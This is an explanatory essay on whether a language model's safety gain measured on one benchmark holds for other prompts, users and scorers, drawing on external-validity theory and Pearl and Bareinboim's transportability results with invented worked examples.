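# When a Safety Improvement on One Benchmark Holds for Other Prompts and Users

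## What it means for a safety gain to hold elsewhere

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test for safety largely with benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts and a procedure for judging whether a model's answer to each one is safe. Some prompts ask for help with a crime, and others try to draw out slurs or encouragement to self-harm. The developer runs a model on the collection, counts the unsafe answers, changes the model and counts again. If the count falls, the next question is whether it would also fall on prompts outside the collection, such as those written by other testers, those in other languages, and whatever people type when they use the model. Social scientists and statisticians have long asked the same question about trials of teaching methods and social programmes. They usually call it external validity,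 though some economists and philosophers reject the term. It means the extent to which an effect found in one study holds for other people, settings, treatments or measures.

In a hypothetical but typical case, a developer's model gives unsafe answers to 300 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a benchmark. The developer trains the model further on examples of refusals, and the new version gives unsafe answers to 100 of the same requests. In the release announcement, the developer calls the new model safer.

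### The gain as an average

The unsafe rate is the share of prompts to which a model gives an answer that counts as unsafe. Here it fell from 30% to 10%, a safety gain of 20 percentage points. In symbols:

$$\Delta_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,h(\text{old model}, x) - h(\text{new model}, x)\,]$$

The letter x stands for a prompt, and P for the prompt distribution, meaning the kinds of prompts in a collection or in use and how often each kind occurs. The function h is 1 if the model's answer to x is unsafe and 0 if it is not, and E is the average over prompts drawn from P. (A model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. In that case h is the share of its answers that are unsafe.)

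The value of h depends on the scorer, the procedure that turns an answer into a safety score, including the judge (a person or another model), the rubric, the scale and the threshold. A scorer that flags only complete, working instructions and one that flags any partial help can produce different gains from the same answers.

Each prompt adds +1 to the sum if the answer went from unsafe with the old model to safe with the new one, −1 if it went from safe to unsafe, and 0 if nothing changed. The gain is a net figure, so a 20-point gain on 1,000 prompts could mean that 200 answers became safe and none became unsafe, or that 250 became safe and 50 became unsafe. In the second case, the new model would be less safe than the old one on a set made up mostly of prompts like those 50.

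The developer measured the gain on a source population, which consists of the prompts, users and conditions in the test. The target population consists of the prompts, users and conditions that somebody wants to make a claim about. A school choosing a homework assistant has a different target from a bank choosing a customer-service bot, and neither target necessarily resembles the 1,000 requests.

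### Four claims that sound alike

"The new model is safer" can carry over to a target in at least four senses:

- The new model's unsafe rate is the same there.
- The gain over the old model has the same size.
- The gain has the same sign, so the new model is still better than the old one, by some amount.
- Several models, including rivals from other developers, come out in the same order.

Some made-up figures show how far these can come apart.

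| Prompts | Old model | New model | Rival model | Gain, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30% | 10% | 15% | 20 points |
| Requests disguised as fiction | 50% | 30% | 25% | 20 points |
| Requests from teenagers | 18% | 10% | 14% | 8 points |
| Requests in another language | 8% | 10% | 9% | −2 points |

On the disguised requests, the gain is the same as on the benchmark, but the new model's unsafe rate is three times as high and the rival is now safer. With the teenagers, the new model's unsafe rate is the same as on the benchmark and it is still safer than the old model and the rival, but the gain is less than half as large. In the last row, the change made the model less safe than the old one. Anyone who checked only the new model would miss this and conclude that the result had carried over, because its unsafe rate is 10%, just as on the benchmark.

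If the size of a gain carries over, so does its sign. The sign also carries over if the full ranking of models does, provided the ranking includes both the old and the new model. If only the new model's unsafe rate carries over, the gain may not, because it depends just as much on the old model's rate.

What counts as the "same size" also depends on the scale. The developer could describe the benchmark result as a drop of 20 percentage points or as a cut of two-thirds. If the old model's unsafe rate on disguised requests is 50%, the same drop in points would give the new model a rate of 30%, while the same proportional cut would give it a rate of about 17%. The choice of scale does not affect whether the gain is positive.

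"Same order" is also ambiguous. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, distinguish several questions about rankings, including whether a given model keeps its place, whether the best models stay the same, and whether the whole ranking is stable. In the table, the old model is last on both the benchmark and disguised requests, but the model in first place changes.

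The claim needed depends on the decision. A regulator who sets a ceiling on unsafe answers needs their rate. A developer weighing the gain against the cost of the extra training needs the size of the gain, but one simply choosing whether to ship the old version or the new one needs only its sign, which shows whether the new version is safer. A customer comparing vendors needs the order in which their models rank on safety.

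### Did the change cause the fall?

A safety gain is meant to be a causal effect, that is, the difference a change makes to an outcome when everything else stays the same. Nobody can observe this difference directly in a patient, who either takes a drug or does not. A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and each group's results can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other. Language models are easier to compare because a tester can give the same prompt to the model with and without the change.

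The standard name for this part of the problem, external validity, comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. In *External Validity*, a review of the field, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) credit his 1957 paper with introducing the distinction between internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns the experiment itself. Campbell phrased the question as "did in fact the experimental stimulus make some significant difference in this specific instance" (quoted in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments).

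Even when both versions answer every prompt, a measured safety gain may not come from a change in the model. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) lists eight threats to internal validity, including statistical regression, which arises when researchers select subjects for their extreme scores. Suppose a team builds its benchmark from prompts that drew an unsafe answer from the old model, and records the old model's unsafe rate as 100%. If those prompts draw unsafe answers on only 60% of tries, running the old model again would show a "gain" of 40 points. A simple remedy is to run both versions afresh after choosing the prompts.

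Campbell and Stanley defined external validity more broadly than most later users of the term: "To what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables can this effect be generalized?" All four have counterparts in a model evaluation. The populations are the prompts and the people who write them. The settings are the conditions under which the model answers, such as the operator's standing instructions, the length of the conversation, or a scaffold (software around the model that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls). The treatment is whatever the developer did, such as refusal training, which may or may not work on another model or in a slightly different form. The measurement variable is the scorer.

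Campbell and Stanley also warn that internal and external validity are frequently at odds, and they clearly are here. Using single, fixed, typed prompts and one fixed judge keeps the comparison clean, but it is also much of the reason a benchmark differs from ordinary use.

An effect fails to carry over when its size depends on a feature, called a moderator, that differs between source and target. If refusal training works on plainly worded requests and hardly at all on disguised ones, disguise is a moderator, and the gain will be smaller on a target with many disguised requests. EGAP points out that a feature associated with a larger or smaller effect may only be a proxy for another feature that nobody recorded. Disguised requests tend to be long, so the training could be failing because of their length. A tester can separate the two by also writing long plain requests and short disguised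 ones. In the formal theory of carrying effects between populations, researchers represent such differences in a causal graph, called a selection diagram, to work out which features they need to measure.

### Three ways for the claim to go wrong

Even if the comparison is clean, the claim that the new model is safer can still be wrong because there were too few prompts, because the score does not measure the harm the developer named, or because the target differs from the source. These errors have different remedies.

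With too few prompts, sampling error can be large. If the 1,000 requests are independent draws from P, with 250 repaired and 50 spoiled, the usual 95% interval for the gain runs from about 17 to 23 points. With 100 requests and the same proportions, it runs from about 10 to 30. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can support, gives three conditions that together justify using a score to predict performance on new cases of the same sort. The test data must be independent of the model, which training on the benchmark's prompts would violate. The data must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Nobody can directly test the condition about draws. If a small team wrote the benchmark by hand, it is hard even to say what the distribution is, beyond "prompts this team would think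 of", and the interval above applies only to that population.

Construct validity is the match between a score and what it is supposed to measure. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, use the example of a doctor who measures a disease by fever, cools the patient with ice and declares the disease cured. A scorer that looks for phrases of apology can lead to the same mistake, since a model that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway would pass as safe. Adding prompts does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model apologises.

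External validity here means whether a safety gain measured on one benchmark also holds for the target, which may contain other prompts, users or conditions. This remains in doubt even when the sample is large and the scorer is sound.

Researchers do not draw these distinctions consistently. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, describes construct validity as "an external validity issue". Matteucci and Neumann define external validity as the probability that two independent, equally sized repetitions of a study give results within a chosen distance of each other. Both repetitions draw their conditions from a population the experimenter has specified, so this definition is closer to what this section calls sampling error. Findley and colleagues reserve "generalizability" for inference from a sample to the population it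 came from and "transportability" for inference to a different population. Most disputes about safety benchmarks concern transportability.

Different results from two scorers can raise a question of construct or external validity. If both scorers are meant to detect usable weapons instructions but show different gains, at least one has a construct problem. If one detects weapons instructions and the other detects harassment, both may be sound, and the question is whether an effect on one harm extends to another.

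### Why "safer" needs all of them

Esterling and colleagues argue that a clean experiment alone does not establish a general causal claim. In their fictional running example, a research group has the court in Riverside County, California, mail reminders to people summoned for jury duty. Half the recipients, chosen at random, get a standard reminder, and half get a warning of fines or imprisonment. Turnout is 10 percent higher with the warning, and the group publishes the finding that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. It then repeats the experiment in neighboring Orange County, which is richer, and finds no effect.

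Esterling and colleagues write the general form of such a claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the outcome and γ the conditions. It can be false in exactly four places, and the developer's claim that refusal training makes the model safer is exposed at each of them:

- The cause may carry the wrong label. Perhaps the warning postcards worked because their text was longer. Likewise, refusals are short, and the new model may have learned mainly to write short answers, which contain fewer usable instructions.
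- The causal link may be missing, as when the fall comes from the way the team selected its prompts.
- The outcome may carry the wrong label. A court clerk might record valid excuses as attendance, much as a scorer might record apologies as safety.
- The conditions may be wrong or, more often, absent. The announcement does not mention any.

A clean experiment shows only that something the developer did caused a change in what the scorer recorded, on those prompts at that time. Concluding that "refusal training reduces harmful help" requires further assumptions about labels and conditions, which researchers should arguably state and defend just as much as the randomisation.

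Esterling and colleagues give no kind of validity priority, because the general claim fails if any kind is missing. Campbell and Stanley disagree, treating internal validity as the basic minimum without which an experiment cannot be interpreted. The disagreement matters little in practice for comparisons between models. Running two versions on the same prompts takes little effort, so internal validity is usually the easy part to establish, and most of the doubt is about the labels and the conditions.

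Their definition of external validity also differs from the usual one, as Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2023) explain at length in *The Necessity of Construct and External Validity for Generalized Causal Claims*, an earlier version of the paper. Traditionally, a finding has external validity if it holds across many settings. On their definition, a claim has it if it names the right conditions, however narrow. A match that fails to light in a vacuum does not count against the claim that striking a match causes fire where there is oxygen. Similarly, a developer could claim that the training lowers the unsafe rate for single, plainly worded requests in English, and a failure in Swahili would not count against that claim. It would count against a claim that the training makes the model "safer", with no conditions named. But the failure alone would not show which condition was missing. After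 the Orange County result, the jury researchers could not tell whether something in Riverside had helped the warning work or something in Orange County had suppressed its effect.

The developer could say that the announcement was only ever about those 1,000 requests. Esterling and colleagues call this move the historicist's refuge, where the researcher gives up the general claim and keeps a fact about one time and place. The position is consistent if the announcement claims nothing broader, but it gives the school and the bank no reason to prefer the new model.

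## Formal conditions for carrying an effect to a new population

A developer who tells a school that a new model will be safer there because it was safer on a benchmark is assuming that the school's prompts and pupils have something in common with the benchmark. Since Campbell and Stanley, methodologists have mostly written about what can go wrong with this kind of inference. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out to state the conditions under which it is valid. They suspect that researchers avoid stating such conditions because listing threats looks prudent while making an assumption explicit attracts criticism, so people "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

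Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Elias Bareinboim, then a doctoral candidate there, pose a problem in which researchers have run an experiment in a source population but can only observe the target population. The researchers also have some beliefs about where the two populations may differ. The theory is a method for working out whether the experiment, the observations and these beliefs are enough to determine the effect in the target population and, if so, by what formula.

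### Causal graphs and the do operator

The starting point is a structural causal model. This is a list of variables with a function for each one, which fixes its value from some of the other variables and from background factors outside the model. With Z for a patient's age, X for the treatment and Y for recovery, a model might be

$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \quad x = f_X(z, u_X), \quad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)$$

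where each u stands for background factors. The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every listed variable in its function, so here the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. If an unmeasured factor influences two variables, a dashed, two-headed arc joins them. Nobody has to know the functions themselves. The assumptions lie mainly in what the graph leaves out. Without the arrow Z → Y, for instance, age would make no difference to recovery except through the treatment.

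The operation do(x) represents an experiment by replacing the model's function for X with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of outcome y in this altered model. It can be very different from P(y|x), the share with outcome y among people who happened to get x.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, illustrate the difference with a clinic that gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. If the example's one free parameter is 0.1, treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of all patients and treatment 1 only the youngest 30%. But treatment 1 looks better in the clinic's records. Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do.

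A tester who runs two versions of a language model on the same prompts sets the model version directly, so the test estimates P(unsafe|do(old model)) and P(unsafe|do(new model)). The safety gain is the difference between them. Logs from ordinary use give only P(unsafe|old model) and P(unsafe|new model). If cautious customers upgrade first, the new version will look safer in the logs than it is.

### Open and blocked paths

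Two variables in a graph can be statistically related only if an open path joins them. A path may run along arrows in either direction. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path in either of these cases:

- The set includes a variable on the path that sends out an arrow along it.
- The path has a collider, a variable where two arrowheads meet, and the set includes neither the collider nor anything the collider affects.

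Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two variables, opens a path between them. Suppose someone tosses two coins independently and reports that at least one came up tails. Given the report, heads on one coin implies tails on the other. A set that blocks every path between two variables "d-separates" them, which means they are independent given that set in every distribution the graph allows.

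Pearl's do-calculus, from 1995, uses d-separation to rewrite expressions that contain do. One of its three rules replaces an action with an observation, and another deletes an action that has no effect. The remaining one, Rule 1, deletes an observation that adds no information:

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w)$$

It applies if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, explains that the calculus was originally meant to remove every do from an expression, so that researchers could estimate it without an experiment. In transport, some experimental terms can stay because the source supplies an experiment. The aim is for those terms not to depend on anything that differs between the populations.

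### Three stories about two cities

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the problem with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York. The trial gives the effect of a treatment at each value of a variable Z, and Z has a different distribution in New York. How to account for this difference depends on what Z is.

**Age.** New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can re-weight the age-specific results:

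$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The effect is the formula's result with the treatment minus its result without it. With made-up numbers, suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 points in younger people and 30 points in older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles and 65% of people in New York are older, the average effect is 16 points in Los Angeles and 23 points in New York. Demographers have used this method, called standardisation, for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim ask when it is correct.

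**Language skill.** Now suppose neither study recorded age, but both recorded language skill, which is correlated with age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. In Los Angeles, say, the older 30% are exactly the people with high skill, and in New York, 65% of people have high skill.

One explanation is that New York has the same mix of ages as Los Angeles, but half of its younger residents have high skill too. The effect in New York is then 16 points, and the right formula makes no adjustment:

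$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x))$$

Re-weighting by skill would give 23 points, which is wrong because the effect among highly skilled people also differs between the cities. It is 30 points in Los Angeles but about 19 in New York, where more than half of this group is young.

The other explanation is that 65% of New Yorkers are older, and skill varies with age as it does in Los Angeles. In that case, the answer of 23 points is correct.

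A survey of language skill would find 65% in either case. Pearl and Bareinboim point out more generally that any joint distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that can arise when Z is a proxy for age can also arise when Z is age itself, yet the two cases need different formulas. To choose between the formulas, the researchers would need to record people's ages or know why New Yorkers score higher, because more data on the same three variables would not help.

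Prompt length can mislead in the same way when used as a proxy for disguise. If a bank's customers write long prompts only because they paste in documents, re-weighting a safety gain by length would correct for a difference that doesn't affect the gain.

**A biomarker.** In the last story, Z is something the treatment changes on its way to the outcome, such as cholesterol level. The treatment also affects the outcome directly. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that a long trial shows cholesterol to be a good predictor of heart disease, and that manufacturers then start selling cholesterol-lowering products to the public. The target here is the same city at a later date. The overall distribution of cholesterol no longer gives the right weights, because it mixes treated and untreated people. Each treatment group needs its own:

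$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x)$$

This formula assumes that the populations differ only in how cholesterol responds to the treatment, and that no hidden factor influences both treatment and cholesterol. If health-conscious people are more likely to take the drug and also eat better, P*(z|x) reflects their diet as well as the drug. A change in P(z|x) could come from a new response to the drug or from a change in who takes it, and the data again cannot distinguish the two. A small randomised trial in the target population that measured only cholesterol would make the assumption about hidden factors unnecessary.

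Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) give other examples with the same structure in *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics*. A policy affects its results through how carefully staff carry it out. Pilot schemes in poor countries often employ unusually well-qualified officials, so this care may fall when a government expands the policy. An advertising campaign works partly through how often people see the advertisement, which may differ between desktop computers and phones.

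### Selection diagrams

The three stories differ in which mechanism varies between the populations. To record this, Pearl and Bareinboim add "selection nodes", written S, to the causal graph. Both populations must share one graph, though their functions may differ. The selection diagram keeps all its arrows and gains an arrow from an S node to a variable wherever the variable's function, or the distribution of its background factors, might differ between the two. Moving to the target then amounts to conditioning on a particular value of S:

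$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$$

S points to age in the first story, to skill in the version of the second where New Yorkers learn the language earlier, and to cholesterol in the third.

Leaving an S node off a variable is a substantive assumption that both populations share its mechanism, while adding one only allows that the mechanisms might differ. If a researcher put an S node on every variable to be cautious, the source experiment would be useless, and any estimate would have to come from the target population's data.

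In a selection diagram for the developer and the school, X could be the model version, Z the kind of prompt and Y whether the scorer counts the answer as unsafe. An arrow from S to Z allows the pupils' mix of prompts to differ from the benchmark's. Leaving out an arrow from S to Y means assuming that, for each kind of prompt, each version gives unsafe answers as often at the school as on the benchmark. This assumption would fail if pupils disguised the same kind of request more skilfully than the benchmark's writers did. It would also fail if the school used a different scorer, because Y is what the scorer records.

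Selection nodes represent differences between populations, not how researchers drew a sample. Pearl and Bareinboim leave sampling to separate work on selection bias. Hünermund and Bareinboim explain that if the outcome influences which cases enter a sample, researchers cannot recover the effect from that sample alone without stronger assumptions. A benchmark made up of prompts that an earlier model failed on comes close to this case.

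### Definitions and theorems

An effect is *transportable* if the source's experiments and observations, together with the target's observations, determine a single value for it in every pair of models that fits the selection diagram. It is *directly transportable* if it is the same in both populations, as when New Yorkers differ only in learning the language earlier. It is *trivially transportable* if the target's observations alone determine it. Hünermund and Bareinboim say that researchers often assume direct transportability for convenience, and that this assumption probably fails in many settings.

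A set of variables T is *S-admissible* if T and the treatment X together d-separate the outcome Y from every selection node in the diagram with the arrows into X removed. Once T and X are fixed, knowing which population a case comes from doesn't help predict its outcome. Age is S-admissible in the age story. No adjustment is needed in the story about early learners, because the empty set is S-admissible there.

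Pearl and Bareinboim prove three theorems about when transport is possible.

**Theorem 1.** An effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can turn P(y|do(x), s) into an expression in which S appears only in terms without do. The source experiment then supplies the terms that contain do, and observations in the target supply those that contain S. The theorem also covers effects within a subgroup.

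**Theorem 2.** The effect within each level of Z is transportable, and the same in both populations, if Z is S-admissible. The proof takes two steps. By the definition of selection nodes,

$$P^*(y \mid do(x), z) = P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)$$

S-admissibility is exactly the condition under which Rule 1 allows s* to be deleted, which leaves P(y|do(x), z), the result from the source.

The re-weighting formula follows when Z consists of measured variables that the treatment cannot affect. Splitting the target effect by levels of Z gives

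$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*)$$

The term s* drops out of the left-hand factor by Theorem 2. The treatment cannot change Z, so do(x) drops out of the right-hand factor, which becomes P*(z).

A selection node that points only at X can therefore also be ignored. New Yorkers may be more eager for the treatment than people in Los Angeles, but this does not change what the treatment would do, because the trial assigned it at random. Likewise, a school's preference for the new model does not by itself affect the safety gain there.

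**Theorem 3** extends the method to variables that the treatment does affect. The average effect is transportable if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. It is trivially transportable.
2. Some set Z, which the treatment may affect, is S-admissible, and P*(z|do(x)) is itself transportable.
3. Some set W d-separates X from Y in the diagram without the arrows into those treatment variables that are not ancestors of W, and P*(w|do(x)) is itself transportable.

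Under condition 3, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome once W is known, so the target effect is the sum over w of P*(y|w)P*(w|do(x)). The biomarker example meets condition 2 because cholesterol is S-admissible and no hidden factor links it to the treatment. P*(z|do(x)) therefore equals P*(z|x), which can be estimated from observations in the target population.

Conditions 2 and 3 replace one transport problem with another, but the new one lies closer to the treatment, so the process comes to an end. Pearl and Bareinboim work through a graph in which the treatment affects W, W affects Z, and the populations differ only in the mechanism for Z. Z is S-admissible, which leaves P*(z|do(x)) to find. W separates the treatment from Z, which leaves P*(w|do(x)), and this is the same in both populations. The result is

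$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z) \sum_w P(w \mid do(x))\, P^*(z \mid w)$$

Every term in the formula comes from the experiment except P*(z|w), which requires only observations in the target population. Researchers can therefore use the formula as a list of what to measure. Applying the same procedure to a larger graph shows that they don't need to measure two of the variables.

The definitions assume that people in the target population are already receiving the treatment, so someone can observe their outcomes. Before a release, a developer has no such records for the new model. The bank may know what its customers ask about, which is P*(z), but nobody knows how the new version answers them. The developer can then use only two of the three formulas from the city stories, plain re-weighting and direct transport. Running both versions on the bank's own prompts would remove this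 limit, but the developer would then have little need to transport the effect.

### When no formula exists

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, identify the smallest graph in which an effect cannot be transported. In this graph, a treatment X affects an outcome Y, a hidden factor U influences both, and a selection node points at Y. To prove that no transport formula exists, they construct two models that match on everything the researchers could measure but give different values for the effect of interest.

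In both models, U is a fair coin flip coded 0 or 1, and without intervention people choose X = U. In the source population, Y is 1 in both models if X and U differ and 0 if they match. In the target population, this rule is reversed in model A, while Y is always 1 in model B.

| Probability that Y = 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Source, people choose X | 0 | 0 |
| Source, experiment sets X = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
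| Target, people choose X | 1 | 1 |
| Target, experiment sets X = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

(The last line of the published proof swaps the two values in the bottom row, but the proof's own truth table gives them as here.)

People in the target always choose the X that matches their U, so observing them cannot show what would happen if the two differed. An experiment there could show this, but the researchers cannot run one. Experiments in the source do not help, because the mechanism for Y is different there. Without the hidden factor U, P*(y|x) in the target would already equal the effect of X on Y.

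A selection node can block transport even if it doesn't point at the outcome. Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss a remedial teaching programme that economists tested in two Indian cities, Mumbai and Vadodara. It raised mathematics scores by similar amounts in both, but raised language scores less in Mumbai, where families were richer and children already read better. If the cities differ only in family income, and income is S-admissible, researchers could take the Vadodara results for each income level and re-weight them to Mumbai's incomes. They can't do this if even one hidden factor influences both income and achievement. Income is then a collider between the selection node and the hidden factor, so holding income fixed opens a path from the selection node to the children's scores.

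Prompts could have the same problem. A writer's skill at manipulation, which no benchmark records, might affect both how long a prompt is and how likely it is to draw an unsafe answer. If prompt lengths differ between the benchmark and the target population, comparing prompts of the same length could mean comparing writers who differ in skill.

The general obstacle is a pattern that Bareinboim and Pearl call an s-hedge. Roughly, an s-hedge is a cluster of variables that includes the treatment and contains a smaller cluster that excludes it. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each cluster, both clusters affect the outcome, and a selection node points into each. An effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for that effect or for any part of it.

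Their algorithm, sID, searches for a formula by breaking the target effect into factors. It checks whether each factor is the same in both populations, so that the source experiment can supply it, or can be computed from observations of the target. If neither holds and the factor cannot be broken down further, the algorithm stops and returns the s-hedge that prevents a solution. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that any formula the algorithm returns is correct, and that it is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. Theorem 3 is not complete and misses some transportable effects. Do-calculus is complete for this task, so the condition in Theorem 1 is necessary as well as sufficient for average effects.

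Because the algorithm is complete, if it finds no formula, neither a better statistical method nor a larger sample of the same data will produce one without further assumptions. The effect may still be identical in the target population, but all the available evidence would look the same if it were different.

Further assumptions can reduce the need for re-weighting. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable may be a moderator. A researcher who assumes that a treatment adds the same number of points at every age would not need to re-weight by age. A similar assumption about safety gains would have to specify whether the gain is constant in points or as a proportion.

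Researchers may also be able to bound the effect within a range. Park and Lee use source data to derive bounds on how well each available action would do in a target environment, a method known as partial transportability. A learning system can then skip actions whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. A developer could likewise use bounds to choose between two versions of a model, provided the whole range for the gain lay above zero.

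### Limited experiments and several sources

The basic theory assumes that researchers can experiment on any variable in the source. In practice, an outside auditor cannot retrain a commercial model but can vary the instructions that come with it. Transporting an effect using only the feasible experiments is called z-transportability, where z stands for the variables that researchers can manipulate. Lee and Honavar (2013) solved this problem in *Causal Transportability of Experiments on Controllable Subsets of Variables*, and Bareinboim and Pearl solved it independently the same year. Both teams give complete algorithms. The test is similar to Theorem 1 but also requires every remaining do-operator to apply to a variable that researchers can manipulate. Whether experiments on instructions can be used to infer anything about the effect of retraining would depend on the graph.

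Results from several sources can sometimes succeed together where each fails alone. In an example from Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, a drug X changes a biomarker Z, which affects survival Y. Population *a* has the same biomarker mechanism as the target but a different survival mechanism. Population *b* has the same survival mechanism but a different biomarker mechanism. Hidden factors prevent transport from either one by itself. But the drug acts on survival only through the biomarker, so each population can supply the part that it shares with the target:

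$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^{(a)}(z \mid do(x))\, P^{(b)}(y \mid do(z))$$

A safety researcher could similarly measure how far refusal training reduces the detail in answers to dangerous requests and, in a separate experiment, give people more or less detailed answers and record how many complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Combining the results would require, among other things, that training affects people's success only through the level of detail.

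Ordinary meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the studies' results. Pearl calls this "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". If a study's population differs from the target population in a way that changes the effect, the study should not go into the average, since it estimates a different effect. It can still make the estimate of any mechanism the two populations share more precise.

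Later work combined several sources with limited experiments, and Bareinboim and Pearl published a completeness proof for that case in 2014. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) reports a problem with one step of the proof, though it still lists the algorithm as complete. The results for a single source do not depend on that step.

### What the theory leaves out

Pearl and Bareinboim say that their methods show what is possible in ideal situations, and they name several complications they don't address. One is finite samples. The formulas treat every probability as known, but a re-weighted estimate can rest on very few cases. If disguised requests make up 5% of a 1,000-prompt benchmark and half of the target population's prompts, half the weight falls on 50 prompts. If the benchmark has no disguised requests, re-weighting can't estimate the effect on them. Another complication is measurement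 error. A classifier that sorts prompts into kinds will misplace some, and the measured effect in a mislabelled group blends the effects for several kinds.

They also set aside uncertainty about the graph and the possibility of hidden factors between any two variables. Everything above takes the selection diagram as given. Researchers can check a diagram against data, and Bareinboim and Pearl mention algorithms that try to infer causal graphs from data where knowledge is lacking. But the language-skill example shows that two diagrams can fit the same data and require different formulas. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that a selection diagram demands more knowledge than a causal graph of either population alone, since someone must judge, at least qualitatively, where the two may differ. They reply that any justified transfer needs this knowledge anyway, and that a diagram lets others see and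 criticise the judgement. Some economists and philosophers doubt that researchers can have such knowledge in practice.

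## Re-weighting a benchmark gain for different prompts: a worked example

The re-weighting formula is easiest to judge with numbers in it. As in the selection diagram for the school, X is the model version, Y an unsafe answer and Z the kind of prompt. Suppose for now that the benchmark and the school differ only in their mix of harmful requests. The gain at the school is then the gain on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common that kind is there:

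$$\Delta_T = \sum_z p_T(z)\,\Delta(z)$$

All the figures for the school in this section are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Old model unsafe | New model unsafe | Gain | Share of benchmark | Share at school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 35% | 10% | 25 points | 80% | 40% |
| Role-play | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 15% | 20% |
| Other language | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 5% | 40% |

On the benchmark, the gain is 0.80 × 25 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 21.5 points. At the school, it is 0.40 × 25 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 0 = 12 points. The new model is still safer than the old one at the school, but the gain is only slightly more than half as large because many pupils write in a language in which the training did not improve safety.

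The estimate of 12 points is also less precise than the benchmark result, because the 50 other-language prompts in a benchmark of 1,000 now carry 40% of the weight. Suppose the training repaired 5 of these 50 and spoiled 5, repaired 30% of direct requests and spoiled 5%, and repaired 20% of role-play prompts and spoiled 10%. The 95% interval then runs from about 6.5 to 17.5 points, and more than four-fifths of the variance comes from the 50 other-language prompts. A developer who knew the target mix in advance would gain more precision by adding prompts of that kind than by enlarging the whole benchmark.

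Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, weight real benchmark results in much the same way. They multiply the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by how often users send prompts of that category. The refusal rates are those of the model Claude 3 Haiku on a benchmark called AIR 2024. The frequencies come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of prompts for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But sexual content is over a hundred times as common in WildChat, so the formula gives about 1 unrefused prompt per 100,000 for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The published table has a much lower figure for sexual content and a much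 higher one for violence than the formula produces. The other two categories match.)

These are rates for one model, not gains, but like the school's 12-point gain, they assume that within each category the model refuses users' prompts as often as benchmark prompts. That is doubtful if a typical WildChat message about sex is milder than a typical benchmark prompt on the same subject.

### A moderator that nobody recorded

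Suppose direct requests at the school also differ from those in the benchmark. Some are explicit, meaning they name the harmful goal. Others are implicit and leave the model to infer it. The training works well on explicit requests and poorly on implicit ones.

| Direct requests | Gain | Share in benchmark | Share at school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 27 points | 90% | 30% |
| Implicit | 7 points | 10% | 70% |

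In the benchmark, these average 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 7 = 25 points, as before. At the school, the gain on direct requests is 0.3 × 27 + 0.7 × 7 = 13 points. The developer who adjusted for the kind of prompt predicted an overall gain of 12 points there, but the true gain is 0.40 × 13 + 0.20 × 10 = 7.2 points.

In the formal theory, the kind and wording of a prompt together form an S-admissible set, but the kind alone does not. The developer could not tell this from the first table, because a uniform gain of 25 points on all direct requests would produce the same row.

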